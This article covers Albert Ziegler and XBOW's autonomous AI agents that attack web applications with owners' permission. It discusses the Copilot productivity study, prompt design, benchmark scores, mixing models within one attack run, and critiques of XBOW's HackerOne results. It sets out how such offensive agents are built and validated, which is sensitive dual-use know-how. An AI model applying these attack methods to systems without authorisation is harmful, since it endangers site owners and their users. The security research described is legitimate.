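# Albert Ziegler on autonomous AI hacking agents and offensive cyber capability

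## From GitHub Copilot to XBOW: career, productivity study and book

Albert Ziegler is a machine-learning engineer and head of AI at XBOW, a company that sells AI agents which break into its customers' web applications to find security flaws before attackers do. He joined from GitHub, which hosts the source code for much of the world's software. At GitHub he helped create Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types, and led a 2022 study of how Copilot's users judged their own productivity. In 2024 he and John Berryman, another early Copilot engineer, published a book on building applications around language models.

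His views on AI hacking matter mainly because he builds an AI hacking system at XBOW and publishes his tests of the models that go into it. He has written posts on the company's blog about how Anthropic's Mythos and Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and several cheaper models perform in offensive security, which means attacking systems with their owners' permission. He has a commercial stake in the subject, since his employer sells the system he builds and tests.

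### Language models, agents and authorised hacking

A language model is an AI system that continues text by repeatedly predicting which fragment (a token) is likely to come next, based on the text so far, and adding it. Because its training text includes programs, it can write code and computer commands as well as prose. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result and picks the next action.

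A penetration test, or pentest, is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find and report its flaws. People learn pentesting partly through capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the goal is to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A bug bounty programme is a company's standing invitation to report flaws in its systems, often for payment. Many companies run their programmes through HackerOne, a platform that also ranks the people who report flaws. XBOW has entered its agent in that ranking.

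### From GitHub to XBOW

Ziegler took a PhD in pure mathematics and computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve at all. He then researched coding productivity at Semmle and moved to GitHub's group for machine learning on code, according to the biography printed with *From AI for Code to AI for Coding* (Ziegler, 2022), his talk at the programming-languages conference ECOOP. Semmle made tools that help engineers find security vulnerabilities in source code. Its founder, Oege de Moor, recounts in *Introducing XBOW* (2024) that he was a professor at Oxford until he founded the firm, which became what is now GitHub Advanced Security.

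In *The AI Evolution*, a talk he gave as GitHub's vice-president of product, Rodriguez (2023) said one catalyst for Copilot was a paper by the two men, whom he called "Oege" and "Albert", and some colleagues. The paper, "An Automated AI Programmer: Fact or Fiction?", circulated inside the company in August 2020. An early attempt to build the tool into code review worked poorly. GitHub released a technical preview in 2021 and the finished product in June 2022.

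Accounts of who did what on Copilot come mostly from the people involved. De Moor writes that he founded it. According to the biography for Ziegler's talk *Crafting Code Suggestions using Large Language Models*, at the KTH university in Stockholm, Ziegler was one of three people who conceived and then implemented it. According to the author note in Berryman and Ziegler (2024), *Prompt Engineering for LLMs*, he was a founding engineer and designed the prompt system, which determines what text the model receives.

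His talks were about that system. At ECOOP he argued that a model that predicts code is still far from being a useful partner for a programmer. At KTH he said the obstacle was that models are good at predicting code written straight from top to bottom, but developers don't write it that way. They jump back to add a parameter, write all the function headings first, or copy a pattern from another file. His remedies included reordering the contents of a file and flattening a whole codebase into one sequence of text before giving it to the model.

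De Moor introduced XBOW to the public in July 2024. His post *Sequoia Capital leads $20M seed round in XBOW* names Ziegler first among four people who had joined de Moor on Copilot and were now at XBOW. The post is dated July 2023, apparently in error, since it cites results from the following summer. The author note of November 2024 and XBOW's *Leadership* page both give Ziegler's title as Head of AI. His work at XBOW includes what he calls model alloys, agents whose successive steps come from different language models.

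### The 2022 Copilot study

GitHub wanted to measure whether Copilot helped people. Counting how often users accept its suggestions is easy, but a programmer may accept a suggestion and then lose time finding that it is wrong and deleting it. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) therefore asked which usage measure best tracks users' own reports of their productivity. All eight authors worked at GitHub.

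The researchers emailed 17,420 users of the free technical preview who had agreed to receive messages. Between 10 February and 6 March 2022 they received 2,047 replies that they could match to usage records, about 12% of those emailed. The paper's introduction gives 2,631 responses, but the methods section and tables use 2,047 or fewer. Respondents rated their agreement with twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 to 5, and the mean of each person's answers was their productivity score.

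The team then used four weeks of code editor records to count how many suggestions Copilot had shown each respondent, how many the respondent had accepted, and how many of those remained unchanged after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. They also counted suggestions that had survived with only modest edits. On average, a respondent saw 1,872 suggestions in that time and accepted 504. Of these, 329 were unchanged after 30 seconds and 241 after ten minutes, so within ten minutes programmers had altered or removed more than half of the suggestions they had accepted.

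The correlations with the productivity score, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, came out as follows.

| Usage measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (accepted ÷ shown) | 0.24 |
| Suggestions accepted per active hour | 0.21 |
| Characters accepted per active hour | 0.16 |
| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after 30 seconds | 0.06 |
| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after 600 seconds | 0.00 |

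Persistence scores higher (0.21 at 30 seconds and 0.17 at 600) if one divides the surviving suggestions by those shown instead of those accepted. But that ratio is the acceptance rate multiplied by the persistence rate, and nearly all of its signal comes from the acceptance rate.

The result surprised the team. In hindsight, they explained it by saying that coding involves more than typing. A rough suggestion that a programmer reworks may help more than a flawless but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes, even though the rough one scores as a failure on a measure of persistence. They also expected that after a while people would edit accepted suggestions like any other part of the file, for reasons unrelated to Copilot. A simpler possible explanation is that someone who likes Copilot may be generous both in accepting its suggestions and in agreeing with survey statements about it.

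The study's design could not separate these explanations. Ziegler and colleagues did not assign some developers to use Copilot and others to work without it, so, as they acknowledged, the study shows correlation, not causation. They also did not measure output, and a developer can feel faster without finishing sooner. The strongest correlation, 0.24, leaves about 94% of the variation in the scores unexplained. Respondents had volunteered for both the preview and the survey, and they accepted slightly more suggestions than Copilot users in general.

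The team also acknowledged that acceptance rate was easy to game. If Copilot split each suggestion in two and offered the halves one after the other, acceptances would rise but users would gain nothing. They recommended the measure for comparing small changes to the model and warned against making it the sole criterion of quality. The numbers date from 2022, when Copilot ran on Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned on public source code, and did little more than complete code at the cursor.

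Controlled trials measure time directly, and their results differ. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues had developers write a small web server, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial by the research organisation METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 real tasks. The 16 developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had lengthened it by 19%. In a follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, though both error ranges included zero. METR judged the data unreliable and the estimated speedups probably too low, because many developers would no longer take part, or submit certain tasks, if they might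 have to work without AI.

### *Prompt Engineering for LLMs*

The "LLMs" in the book's title are large language models, and a prompt is the text that an application sends to such a model. The book builds on the idea that a language model completes documents. Berryman and Ziegler apply this to chatbots too, where the document is the transcript of a conversation between a user and an imagined assistant. Application developers must therefore decide what kind of document the model will continue.

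Berryman had explained the point a year earlier in GitHub's *A developer's guide to prompt engineering and LLMs* (2023), using the example of Dave, whose Wi-Fi box breaks just before the World Cup final. If the application gives the model only Dave's complaint, the model may well continue it as a story in which Dave calls his brother to ask whether they can watch the game at his place. If the application puts the complaint in a transcript of first-rate technical support that ends with the expert's name, the model will probably continue with advice.

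Berryman and Ziegler describe an application as a loop that translates between the user and the model. It turns the user's problem into a document, sends that to the model, and converts the completion into something the user can act on, such as a spoken answer or a line of code. The loop then repeats with the user's response added to the text. A later chapter of the book extends the loop to agents, which use tools and alternate between reasoning and acting.

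Most of the craft lies in choosing the text. For Copilot the obvious choice, the code just above the cursor, wastes much of what the editor has at hand: the file's name and language, the code below the cursor, the other files that the programmer has open. Including everything is no better, because irrelevant text makes the model less accurate and the model can take in only so much at once. The guide gives Copilot's procedure at the time:

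1. Collect candidates, including code from no more than the 20 most recently used tabs.
2. Cut the other files into overlapping snippets of at most 60 lines and score each for its similarity to the current code. The score is the Jaccard similarity: the number of elements that two sets share, divided by the number of distinct elements in both together. It is crude but very quick to compute.
3. Rewrite each piece so that it looks natural in a source file, usually as a comment.
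4. Give every piece a priority and a position. Delete the lowest priorities until the rest fits, then sort what remains by position and join it up.

In about 95% of cases, something had to be cut at the last step. Speed mattered throughout, because the team roughly estimated that every extra 10 milliseconds lowered the chance of a suggestion arriving in time by one percent.

Suppose a programmer has begun a class that reads data from a database and has a similar class for spreadsheet files open in another tab. In the format that the guide describes, the finished prompt might look like this:

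```
# filepath: readers/sql_reader.py
# compare this snippet from readers/csv_reader.py:
# class CsvReader(DataReader):
#     def read(self, source):
#         return parse_rows(open(source))
class SqlReader(DataReader):
    def read(self, source):
```

The model can infer the language and likely purpose of the file from the first line. The commented-out snippet provides a pattern to imitate, in a form common in the training data because programmers often leave old or borrowed code in comments. The programmer's own text has the highest priority and comes last, so that the completion continues it.

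How much of this applies to newer models is debatable. In *Final notes on ‘Prompt Engineering for LLMs’*, Strick van Linschoten (2025) recommended the book but found its emphasis on completion models over chat models confusing in places, and attributed that emphasis to the authors' years working on Copilot.

The advice on testing has aged less. In *Chapter 10. Evaluating LLM Applications*, Berryman and Ziegler recall that the first code anyone wrote for Copilot was the evaluation, before the prompts or the interface. It let the team check whether each later change was an improvement, a mistake or a waste of effort. They distinguish offline evaluation, which uses stored examples, from online evaluation, which gives real users different versions of the application. According to Strick van Linschoten, they recommend starting offline evaluation with at least 10 to 20 examples and either comparing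 the application's answers with known good ones or running the output to see whether it works.

Free text is harder to mark. A second language model can act as judge, but Berryman and Ziegler advise telling it that it is grading someone else's work and having people check its verdicts. For online evaluation, they list five kinds of measurement, from the most to the least straightforward: direct feedback from users, functional correctness, acceptance of suggestions, actual benefit to the user, and incidental signs such as speed. The 2022 study had used acceptance of suggestions as a proxy for actual benefit. A capture-the-flag challenge needs no proxy, because the agent succeeds if it returns the hidden text and fails otherwise.

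## Benchmark tests of XBOW's agent, 2024 to 2025

XBOW first tested its agent on well-known exercises that hackers use for practice, and the agent solved 75% of them. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, de Moor recalled thinking that something must be wrong. Because the exercises were famous, the model might have been repeating solutions from its training data, so XBOW commissioned new ones from several pentesting firms. Waisman (2024) explained in *XBOW validation benchmarks* that the company gave the firms only a list of the types of flaw to cover and let them design the exercises. The firms produced 104 capture-the-flag challenges, each a small web application with its own hidden flag.

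### The 2024 comparison with human pentesters

XBOW then hired five professional pentesters to attempt the same challenges in 40 hours: a principal with more than 20 years' experience, a staff pentester, two seniors and a junior. De Moor (2024), in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, reported that the principal, Federico Muttis, solved 85% and the staff pentester 59%. XBOW's agent also solved 85%, without human help, in 28 minutes. The five people together solved 87.5%, or 91 challenges. Muttis alone solved about 88, so the other four solved about three that he had not.

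XBOW beat all five people on the easy and medium challenges. Muttis came first on the hard ones and XBOW second, which de Moor attributed to the creativity and grasp of context that such problems demand. But Narisetty and Kore (2026), in *Mako*, count 45 easy challenges, 51 medium and only 8 hard ones in the version that XBOW later made public, so a single hard challenge could have decided who came first.

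The comparison of times is weaker than that of scores. Forty hours was the time allowed, and de Moor did not report when each person solved their last challenge. He also did not say how many copies of the agent ran at once, or how many attempts each challenge got. In the podcast he said the way to deal with a model's unpredictability is to run it many times. Running many copies at once is an advantage of software, but it doesn't mean the agent works through one problem 86 times as fast as a person.

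XBOW also commissioned the challenges, hired the competitors and published the result, while selling the product under test. The challenges were exercises, and everyone knew that each application contained a flag. A pentester on an ordinary job has no such assurance, and must also work out where to look and write up the findings for the client. Ziegler blurs this difference when he cites the test in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (2026), writing that XBOW matched a principal pentester's "40-hour manual assessment". That sounds more like a client engagement than a set of exercises.

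### The coordinator and the solver agent

A test of a whole website starts with discovery, in which XBOW's system maps the site's pages, the software behind them and the places where an attacker might get in. A coordinator runs throughout the test, keeping track of this map, ranking the leads and dividing the work into narrow tasks. Each task goes to a solver agent, which has to demonstrate one type of flaw in one part of the site, such as a search form that lets an outsider read the site's database. According to *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025), each test includes hundreds of such tasks.

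The solver's actions are terminal commands, Python scripts or calls to XBOW's own hacking tools, and XBOW's software vets each one before running it. The system stops each solver after 80 actions. Some solvers would succeed if they ran longer, but Ziegler found it more efficient to start a new one without the old one's accumulated misunderstandings and false assumptions. For example, if a solver wrongly concludes at action 10 that a form is secure, that conclusion is still in its input at action 70.

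Restarting suits the solver's task, which Ziegler likens to prospecting. The agent digs in many places, follows false leads for a while, and may then strike gold somewhere else. Fifty failed actions may leave it no closer to the flaw, so a restart loses little. In much other agent work, each step brings the goal closer. An agent adding a feature to a program, for example, can write a function, run the tests and fix whatever fails, and would lose that progress if it started over. The solver needs a couple of great ideas among the dead ends, and Ziegler's next step was to get those ideas from more than one model.

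### Model alloys

By 2025 the solver was so good at the original challenges that they were mostly no longer useful, and XBOW collected harder ones from open-source projects it had tested. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 then had the best average of any single model, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was better on some individual challenges. Either model alone may get stuck on a challenge that takes five good ideas if three are of a kind that Sonnet readily produces and two are of a kind that Gemini does.

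A model alloy lets both contribute to the same attempt. In outline, with the safety check left out, the loop looks like this:

```
conversation = task_description
for step in range(80):
    model = random.choice([sonnet, gemini])
    action = model(conversation)
    result = run(action)
    conversation += action + result
```

The conversation has only one assistant, and the software attributes every earlier action to it, whichever model wrote the action. Neither model therefore gets any sign that the other exists. For example, Sonnet might propose fetching a page. Gemini then receives the page and the request, as if Gemini had made the request, and proposes logging in as the administrator. At the next step, Sonnet may continue from that login as if Sonnet had proposed it.

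An alloy makes no more model calls than an ordinary solver, which made it more appealing than other ways of combining models, such as having several vote at every step or debate each other. Ziegler thought those methods were too expensive for a search in which most steps make no progress, and preferred to spend the money on more solvers.

Ziegler reported that the success rate rose from 25% to 40% and soon after to 55%, and credited the alloys. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.0 both came out that spring, so part of the rise probably comes from better models. His table of paired runs, which shows the share of challenges that at least one of two agents solved, is a cleaner test.

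| First agent | Second agent | Solved by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.5 | 46.4% |
| Sonnet 4.0 | Sonnet 4.0 | 57.5% |
| Sonnet 4.0 | Gemini 2.5 | 57.2% |
| Alloy of both | Alloy of both | 68.8% |

Two alloyed agents beat two Sonnet agents by 11.3 percentage points. They beat a pair made up of one Sonnet agent and one Gemini agent by 11.6 points, so most of the benefit came from mixing the models within a single attempt. Ziegler dismissed the Sonnet and Gemini pair as not even competitive with running only Sonnet. That is a little harsh, since it trailed the two Sonnet agents by only 0.3 points, even though Gemini was clearly the weaker model.

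Alloys gained more when their two models differed more. Ziegler measured this difference by ranking the challenges by how hard they were for each model, then calculating the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Of the pairs he tested, Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest correlation, at 0.46, and the largest gain. Alloys of models from the same provider didn't help. Mixing Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0, or Sonnet with Anthropic's smaller Haiku, only matched the average of the two models' results.

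#### Why two runs fall short of 80%

If the alloy had a 55% chance of solving each challenge and two runs were independent, at least one run would succeed about 80% of the time (1 − 0.45 × 0.45). The figure in the table is 68.8%. Assuming that the 55% and the 68.8% refer to the same alloy and challenges, the second run solved only 31% of what the first had missed (13.8 of 45 percentage points), well below the 55% that a run solves overall.

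The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain hard challenges. If the solve rate varies from one challenge to another, with mean *m*, the expected result of two runs is

1 − (1 − *m*)² − the variance of the solve rate.

The variance here is about 0.11, a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. This would fit, for example, a set where the agent never solves 27% of the challenges and solves each of the others 75% of the time. Running fresh solvers helps when earlier ones failed through bad luck, but not when a challenge requires an idea that neither model ever produces.

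#### When alloys do not help

Ziegler recommends alloys only for tasks that take at least ten or so model calls and several different ideas. He expects no gain over the average of the two models where progress is steady or where the same tasks are hard for both. An alloy needs at least two models that are good at the task, and a model that is much weaker than the other can lower the alloy's performance. He found that an alloy of unequal models should call the stronger one more often. Alloys can also cost more when prompts are very long, because providers charge less for text that a model has already processed and stored, and both models in an alloy have to store it.

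Others have tested switching between models on programming tasks. SWE-bench (2025), a project that scores agents on fixing real bugs from GitHub, had a very simple agent switch at random between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4. On a sample of 50 bugs, the mixture fixed 39, compared with 33 for Sonnet 4 alone and 32 for GPT-5 alone. Strict alternation between the two also beat both models, fixing 333 of 500 bugs. No other combination beat its best member. For example, GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 31, compared with 32 for GPT-5 alone. These results are consistent with Ziegler's view that the models need to be similarly strong. They fit less well with his view of steady-progress tasks, since fixing a bug is closer to steady work than to prospecting.

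Mixing unequal models looks even worse in *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), in which a weak model started a programming task and a stronger one from the same provider finished it. The stronger model closed only 47% of the quality gap between the two with Anthropic's models, and 36% with OpenAI's. When the researchers deleted the weak model's conversation but kept its code edits, those figures rose to 64% and 84%. The test applies only indirectly to alloys, which switch back and forth between models instead of handing over once. But it supports XBOW's practice of starting fresh solvers, because the stronger model did better without the record of the weaker model's attempts.

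### The GPT-5 test

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, and XBOW put it into the agent in place of the alloy. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, reported these results:

| Measure | Sonnet–Gemini alloy | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges solved on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other set-up's findings found in a single run | 23% | 70% |
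| Median steps to an exploit | 24 | 17 |

The middle row comes from live websites, and its two percentages have different denominators. In a single run, GPT-5 found 70% of the flaws that the alloy had found. The alloy found only 23% of those that GPT-5 had found, so GPT-5 was clearly better. De Moor and Ziegler didn't say how many flaws there were, so it is hard to judge how reliable these percentages are.

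The drop in steps probably overstates the gain in efficiency, because GPT-5 often packed a long series of commands into one step, exploring the site and attempting the next stage of the attack at once. On flaws that let an attacker read a server's files, false positives fell from 18% to zero. But with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a site to run hostile code in a visitor's browser, some of GPT-5's invalid exploits got past XBOW's validator, the separate check on each finding.

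OpenAI had found much less in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published eight days earlier. The company judged that the main reasoning version of GPT-5 was comparable to its predecessor, o3, at hacking and that the model fell below OpenAI's threshold for high cyber risk. The model solved none of five simulated network attacks without hints. An outside firm, then called Pattern Labs, found some improvement over o3. GPT-5 solved 17 of the firm's 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Under its new name, Irregular, the firm wrote in *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* that the model sometimes identified the right path and then failed to take it.

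Both assessments can be right, partly because they measured different things. XBOW's benchmark consists of web flaws, and the solver knows the type of flaw and roughly where to look. OpenAI's challenges also included cryptography and analyzing compiled programs, and its network scenarios required the model to plan and link several attacks.

OpenAI also used a different scoring method, counting a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of 12 attempts, which can hide a large gain in consistency. Suppose an old model solves a challenge in 30% of attempts and a new one in 60%. Testing each model once per challenge would show the success rate doubling on average. With 12 attempts, the old model already has a 98.6% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹²), so the new one can hardly improve on it. De Moor and Ziegler said that GPT-5 found flaws more consistently and also found more elusive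 ones.

De Moor and Ziegler mainly credited the platform, with its tools designed for language models, its team of specialised agents and its coordinator. OpenAI had cautioned that its own results were probably "lower bounds" because better supporting software could raise them. But the alloy ran on the same platform, so the platform alone can't explain the jump from 55% to 79%. GPT-5 must have made better use of it. De Moor and Ziegler pointed to its long but correct shell scripts and its tendency to gather information before settling on a plan. Some earlier reasoning models lacked this tendency. An agent running DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, once reasoned for many minutes before sending the site a single request, then wrote an elaborate exploit in which every address was wrong.

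GPT-5 also did well at hacking without XBOW's platform. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of the research group Palisade, entered it in elite capture-the-flag competitions. It came 25th in one of the year's hardest, ahead of 93% of the human competitors.

### Independent runs of the public challenges

Outsiders cannot repeat XBOW's own tests because the company describes its agent only in outline, though they can check Ziegler's calculations against the data he shared from the alloy runs. David and Gervais (2025), of University College London, complained in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* that XBOW's core methods "lack scientific reproducibility". Outsiders can use the original 104 challenges, which XBOW released later in 2024. David and Gervais ran their open-source system, MAPTA, on these challenges with GPT-5. It solved 80 (76.9%) for a total of $21.38.

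Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, asked how much of such a score comes from specialised software and how much from the model. They ran Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, twice through all 104 challenges with each of three models and added no security-specific planning or memory.

| Model in plain Codex | First pass | Second pass | Solved in either |
|---|---|---|---|
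| GPT-5 | 70 | 70 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 82 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 96 | 99 |

The GPT-5 row has the same pattern as Ziegler's paired runs. The passes solved 81 challenges combined, but would have solved about 93 if they had been independent and had equal odds on every challenge.

With GPT-5, MAPTA's published score was 9.6 percentage points above plain Codex's average. With GPT-5.2, PentestGPT V2 led plain Codex by 5.2 points. Switching plain Codex from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 raised its score by 25 points. GPT-5.5 also had a higher spending limit, but it solved 89 challenges for no more than $0.75 each, which was GPT-5's limit. Codex did worse when given instructions written specially for security work.

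These results count against Ziegler's 2026 claim that "the architecture matters as much as the model", at least on exercises like these. But XBOW's own score supports the claim. The company scored 85% in August 2024, a year before GPT-5 came out, while plain Codex with GPT-5 averaged only 67%. Unless XBOW made many attempts at each challenge, its software must have added a great deal to the models of the time. The benchmark's applications are also small, with one planted flag each, which leaves little for a coordinator to do, so they can't show how much one helps on a large site.

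Recent scores on the public set call for some caution. Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40 of the challenges to run them, and David and Gervais repaired 43. The challenges and discussion of them have been online since 2024. XBOW used a marker string to ask developers to keep the challenges out of training data, but it can't enforce this. Dhakal and colleagues planted new random flags for each run, which prevents a model from recalling a flag but not from recalling how to reach it. Narisetty and Kore, whose company sells security agents, reported that their system solved all 104 challenges. They had built or improved about 50 of its tools while working on those same challenges, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar website.

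## Results on live targets and the HackerOne leaderboard

After the benchmark, XBOW tested its agent on open-source web applications, whose flaws nobody had planted. This was white-box testing, since the agent had the source code. People in the security field then asked how it would do in black-box testing, against a company's running website and without the code. Nico Waisman, XBOW's head of security, explained in XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* (June 2025) that XBOW entered HackerOne's programmes to find out. Their sites ran on everything from the latest technology to 30-year-old systems, and the owners would judge each report. Ziegler took up Waisman's claims in his March 2026 reply to the International AI Safety Report.

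### Choosing the targets

HackerOne's programmes cover hundreds of thousands of potential targets, far more than XBOW could test. The company first had to work out which sites each programme allowed it to attack. Many programmes state their rules in ordinary prose, so XBOW used language models to extract them and corrected some of the results by hand. The process sometimes went wrong, and one programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW.

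XBOW's software then scored the sites on signals such as login forms, firewalls, the underlying technology and the number of endpoints. Large companies often run near-identical copies of a site, for example to test new releases, and a flaw in one copy is likely to exist in the others. XBOW grouped these copies by comparing screenshots and using SimHash, a method that gives similar pages similar fingerprints, so it could concentrate on distinct sites. XBOW's rank therefore reflects how well the company chose its targets as well as how well its agent attacked them.

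### Validators and hallucinated flaws

A live site usually has no hidden flag to show whether an attack worked, and a language model may confidently report a flaw that doesn't exist. In XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities*, Ziegler argues that models make this error because they are good at offering the most plausible explanation of what they see, having learned from many descriptions of past flaws. But a flaw is real only if someone can exploit it on the actual system, so the explanation is only a hypothesis until then. Ziegler wants models to produce such hypotheses freely and a separate process to test them.

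His example is Z-Push, an open-source server that keeps email and calendars on phones up to date. An agent noticed odd behaviour at login and suspected SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider send commands to an application's database. XBOW's software then measured the server's response times and compared them with those for harmless input. It reported the flaw only after the difference proved consistent and repeatable.

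Ziegler also claims that making models smarter can't solve the problem, because even a perfect reasoner has no direct access to the facts. That is too strong for an agent, which can get facts by sending requests to a site and reading its replies. But an agent can misread what it receives. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor working at XBOW, showed one that had mistakenly read its own computer's password file instead of the target's. He presented it in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference. He agreed with Ziegler that models could not yet be trusted to confirm their own findings, but thought this might change, because models from Google and OpenAI had recently reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by checking their own work.

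Dolan-Gavitt used a medical example to explain why validation has to be so accurate. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time. Among 10,000 people, the test will probably flag the one who is ill and about 100 who are healthy, so a positive result means only about a 1% chance of illness. Flaws are also rare among the places an agent checks, so a model that is usually right about each place can still produce mostly false reports.

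XBOW's validators vary by type of flaw. For cross-site scripting, the agent supplies a web address as evidence, and a program opens it in a real browser to check whether harmless test code runs on the intended site. Other validators use a secret string planted where outsiders shouldn't be able to read it, like the flag in an exercise. These are harder to fool, but XBOW couldn't plant strings inside the systems of companies on HackerOne. For several serious types of flaw it had to rely on rules of thumb, which Dolan-Gavitt said let through somewhat more false positives.

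A stricter validator also rejects more real flaws. An agent's proof that it read one particular file on a server might be fake, but if XBOW instead demands a program that can read any file on request, it will miss real flaws that the agent can't exploit so flexibly. Some flaws are hard to confirm with any automatic check because whether they count as flaws depends on what the owner intended. Many home storage devices, for example, let their users read every file by design, so a successful read doesn't prove a flaw. Flaws in an application's business logic, such as a checkout that lets customers skip payment, are difficult for the same reason.

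### First place and what it measured

XBOW began trying its agent on bug bounties in 2024. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, wrote in *Welcome, Hackbots* that it reached 11th place in the United States within three months and that from September it submitted 65 reports, including 20 critical findings. HackerOne calls such AI systems hackbots. XBOW took first place in the US ranking in June 2025. In August, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that it had also come first globally for the second quarter.

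By the time of the June post, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The outcomes that Waisman listed add up to 1,044.

| Status in June 2025 | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The owner accepted the report and dealt with the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The owner acknowledged the flaw but had not resolved it |
| New | 33 | The report had only just come in |
| Pending | 125 | The owner had not finished reviewing it |
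| Duplicate | 208 | The owner already knew of the flaw, or one fix covered several reports |
| Informative | 209 | The owner took note but did not treat it as a flaw to fix |
| Not applicable | 36 | The report did not show a valid, reproducible flaw |

Owners had thus accepted 433 reports, which is 41% of those listed, or 49% excluding the 158 that still awaited a decision. Many of the duplicates were probably real flaws too, and counting all of them as real would bring the share of decided reports to 72%. The post's own figures contradict its claims that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" and that owners triaged them all as real, actionable issues.

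Waisman attributed many of the informative reports to programmes that exclude certain types of flaw, or flaws in other companies' software. A report can then describe a real weakness and still not count. Results varied widely between programmes. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, one commenter said that 22 of XBOW's 24 closed reports at Walt Disney were valid, compared with 3 of 43 at AT&T. Other commenters pointed to differences in what the two programmes covered.

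Waisman also gave severity ratings for the previous 90 days, which he attributed to the programme owners: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These total 885, more than twice the number of reports that owners had accepted, so at least 452 must be for duplicates, rejected reports or reports still under review. The 54 critical ratings may therefore include flaws that owners had not confirmed.

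The leaderboard ranks hackers by reputation, a points system that HackerOne's *Reputation* describes. Under its current rules, an accepted report earns 7 points. A duplicate may earn 2, an informative report earns nothing, and a report marked not applicable loses 5 unless the sender withdraws it first. XBOW's staff had closed most of its 36 not-applicable reports themselves. A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's usual payments. Eight accepted reports with no bounty earn 56 points, about the same as one report with an exceptionally large bounty (57), so a hacker can reach the top with a few major discoveries or a great many ordinary ones.

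XBOW earned its place on the HackerOne leaderboard through volume. HackerOne also calculates an Impact score, which its *Expanding Reputation* defines as the average reputation per bounty, on a scale from 0 to 50. In an interview for CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, Prins put XBOW's score at about 17 and said this reflected mostly low- and medium-severity flaws. HackerOne awards 15 reputation points for a bounty a little below a programme's average and 25 for one above it.

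### Money, types of flaw and the human competition

In 2026 a former security researcher who was building a company in the same field argued that XBOW's publicity had misled people outside the industry. The critic put XBOW's total bounties since February 2024 at under $40,000, well below what professional bug hunters make. De Moor had already told CyberScoop that bounties brought in less than the agent cost to run. The criticism is fair if first place is taken to mean that XBOW was the most commercially successful bug hunter. But reputation doesn't measure earnings, and most of XBOW's triaged reports went to disclosure programmes, which generally don't pay for reports.

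The same critic wrote that cross-site scripting accounted for 90% of XBOW's score, a figure that came from a colleague who had looked at the leaderboard's categories and posted the result on X. HackerOne's own data also show a high share of cross-site scripting. Williams, in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, reported that hackbots had submitted more than 1,100 reports during the period of HackerOne's annual study, that nearly half were valid, and that 78% of the valid ones concerned cross-site scripting. Those figures cover all hackbots, but XBOW alone had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by June 2025, so it probably accounts for much of the total.

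Dolan-Gavitt replied in the Hacker News discussion that cross-site scripting is very common, and that XBOW had also found many critical flaws of other types. It is common, but ease of validation probably matters too. When XBOW tested open-source applications, where it could plant secret strings, cross-site scripting made up only about 52% of the 174 flaws it had reported by the time of his talk. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival bounty platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws such agents find vary greatly in impact but are all relatively easy to test for and confirm with a program. Prins said the agents did not yet excel at finding flaws with a large effect on a business, because that requires understanding what an application is for. De Moor denied that XBOW found only simple flaws and promised to publish more complex examples.

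The critic also argued that freelance human hackers still led the rankings in 2026, even though models had improved greatly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because HackerOne had by then separated individuals from companies and other groups, as it announced in *Hacking in the Age of AI*, so XBOW could no longer displace anyone from the individual table. XBOW had also stopped trying to climb the rankings. Another company's product may have taken its place. EIN Presswire's *AI Penetration Testing Tool HACKBOX.AI Secures First Place in HackerOne's Q4 Rankings* (2026) reported a win for the last quarter of 2025, but it is the company's own press release.

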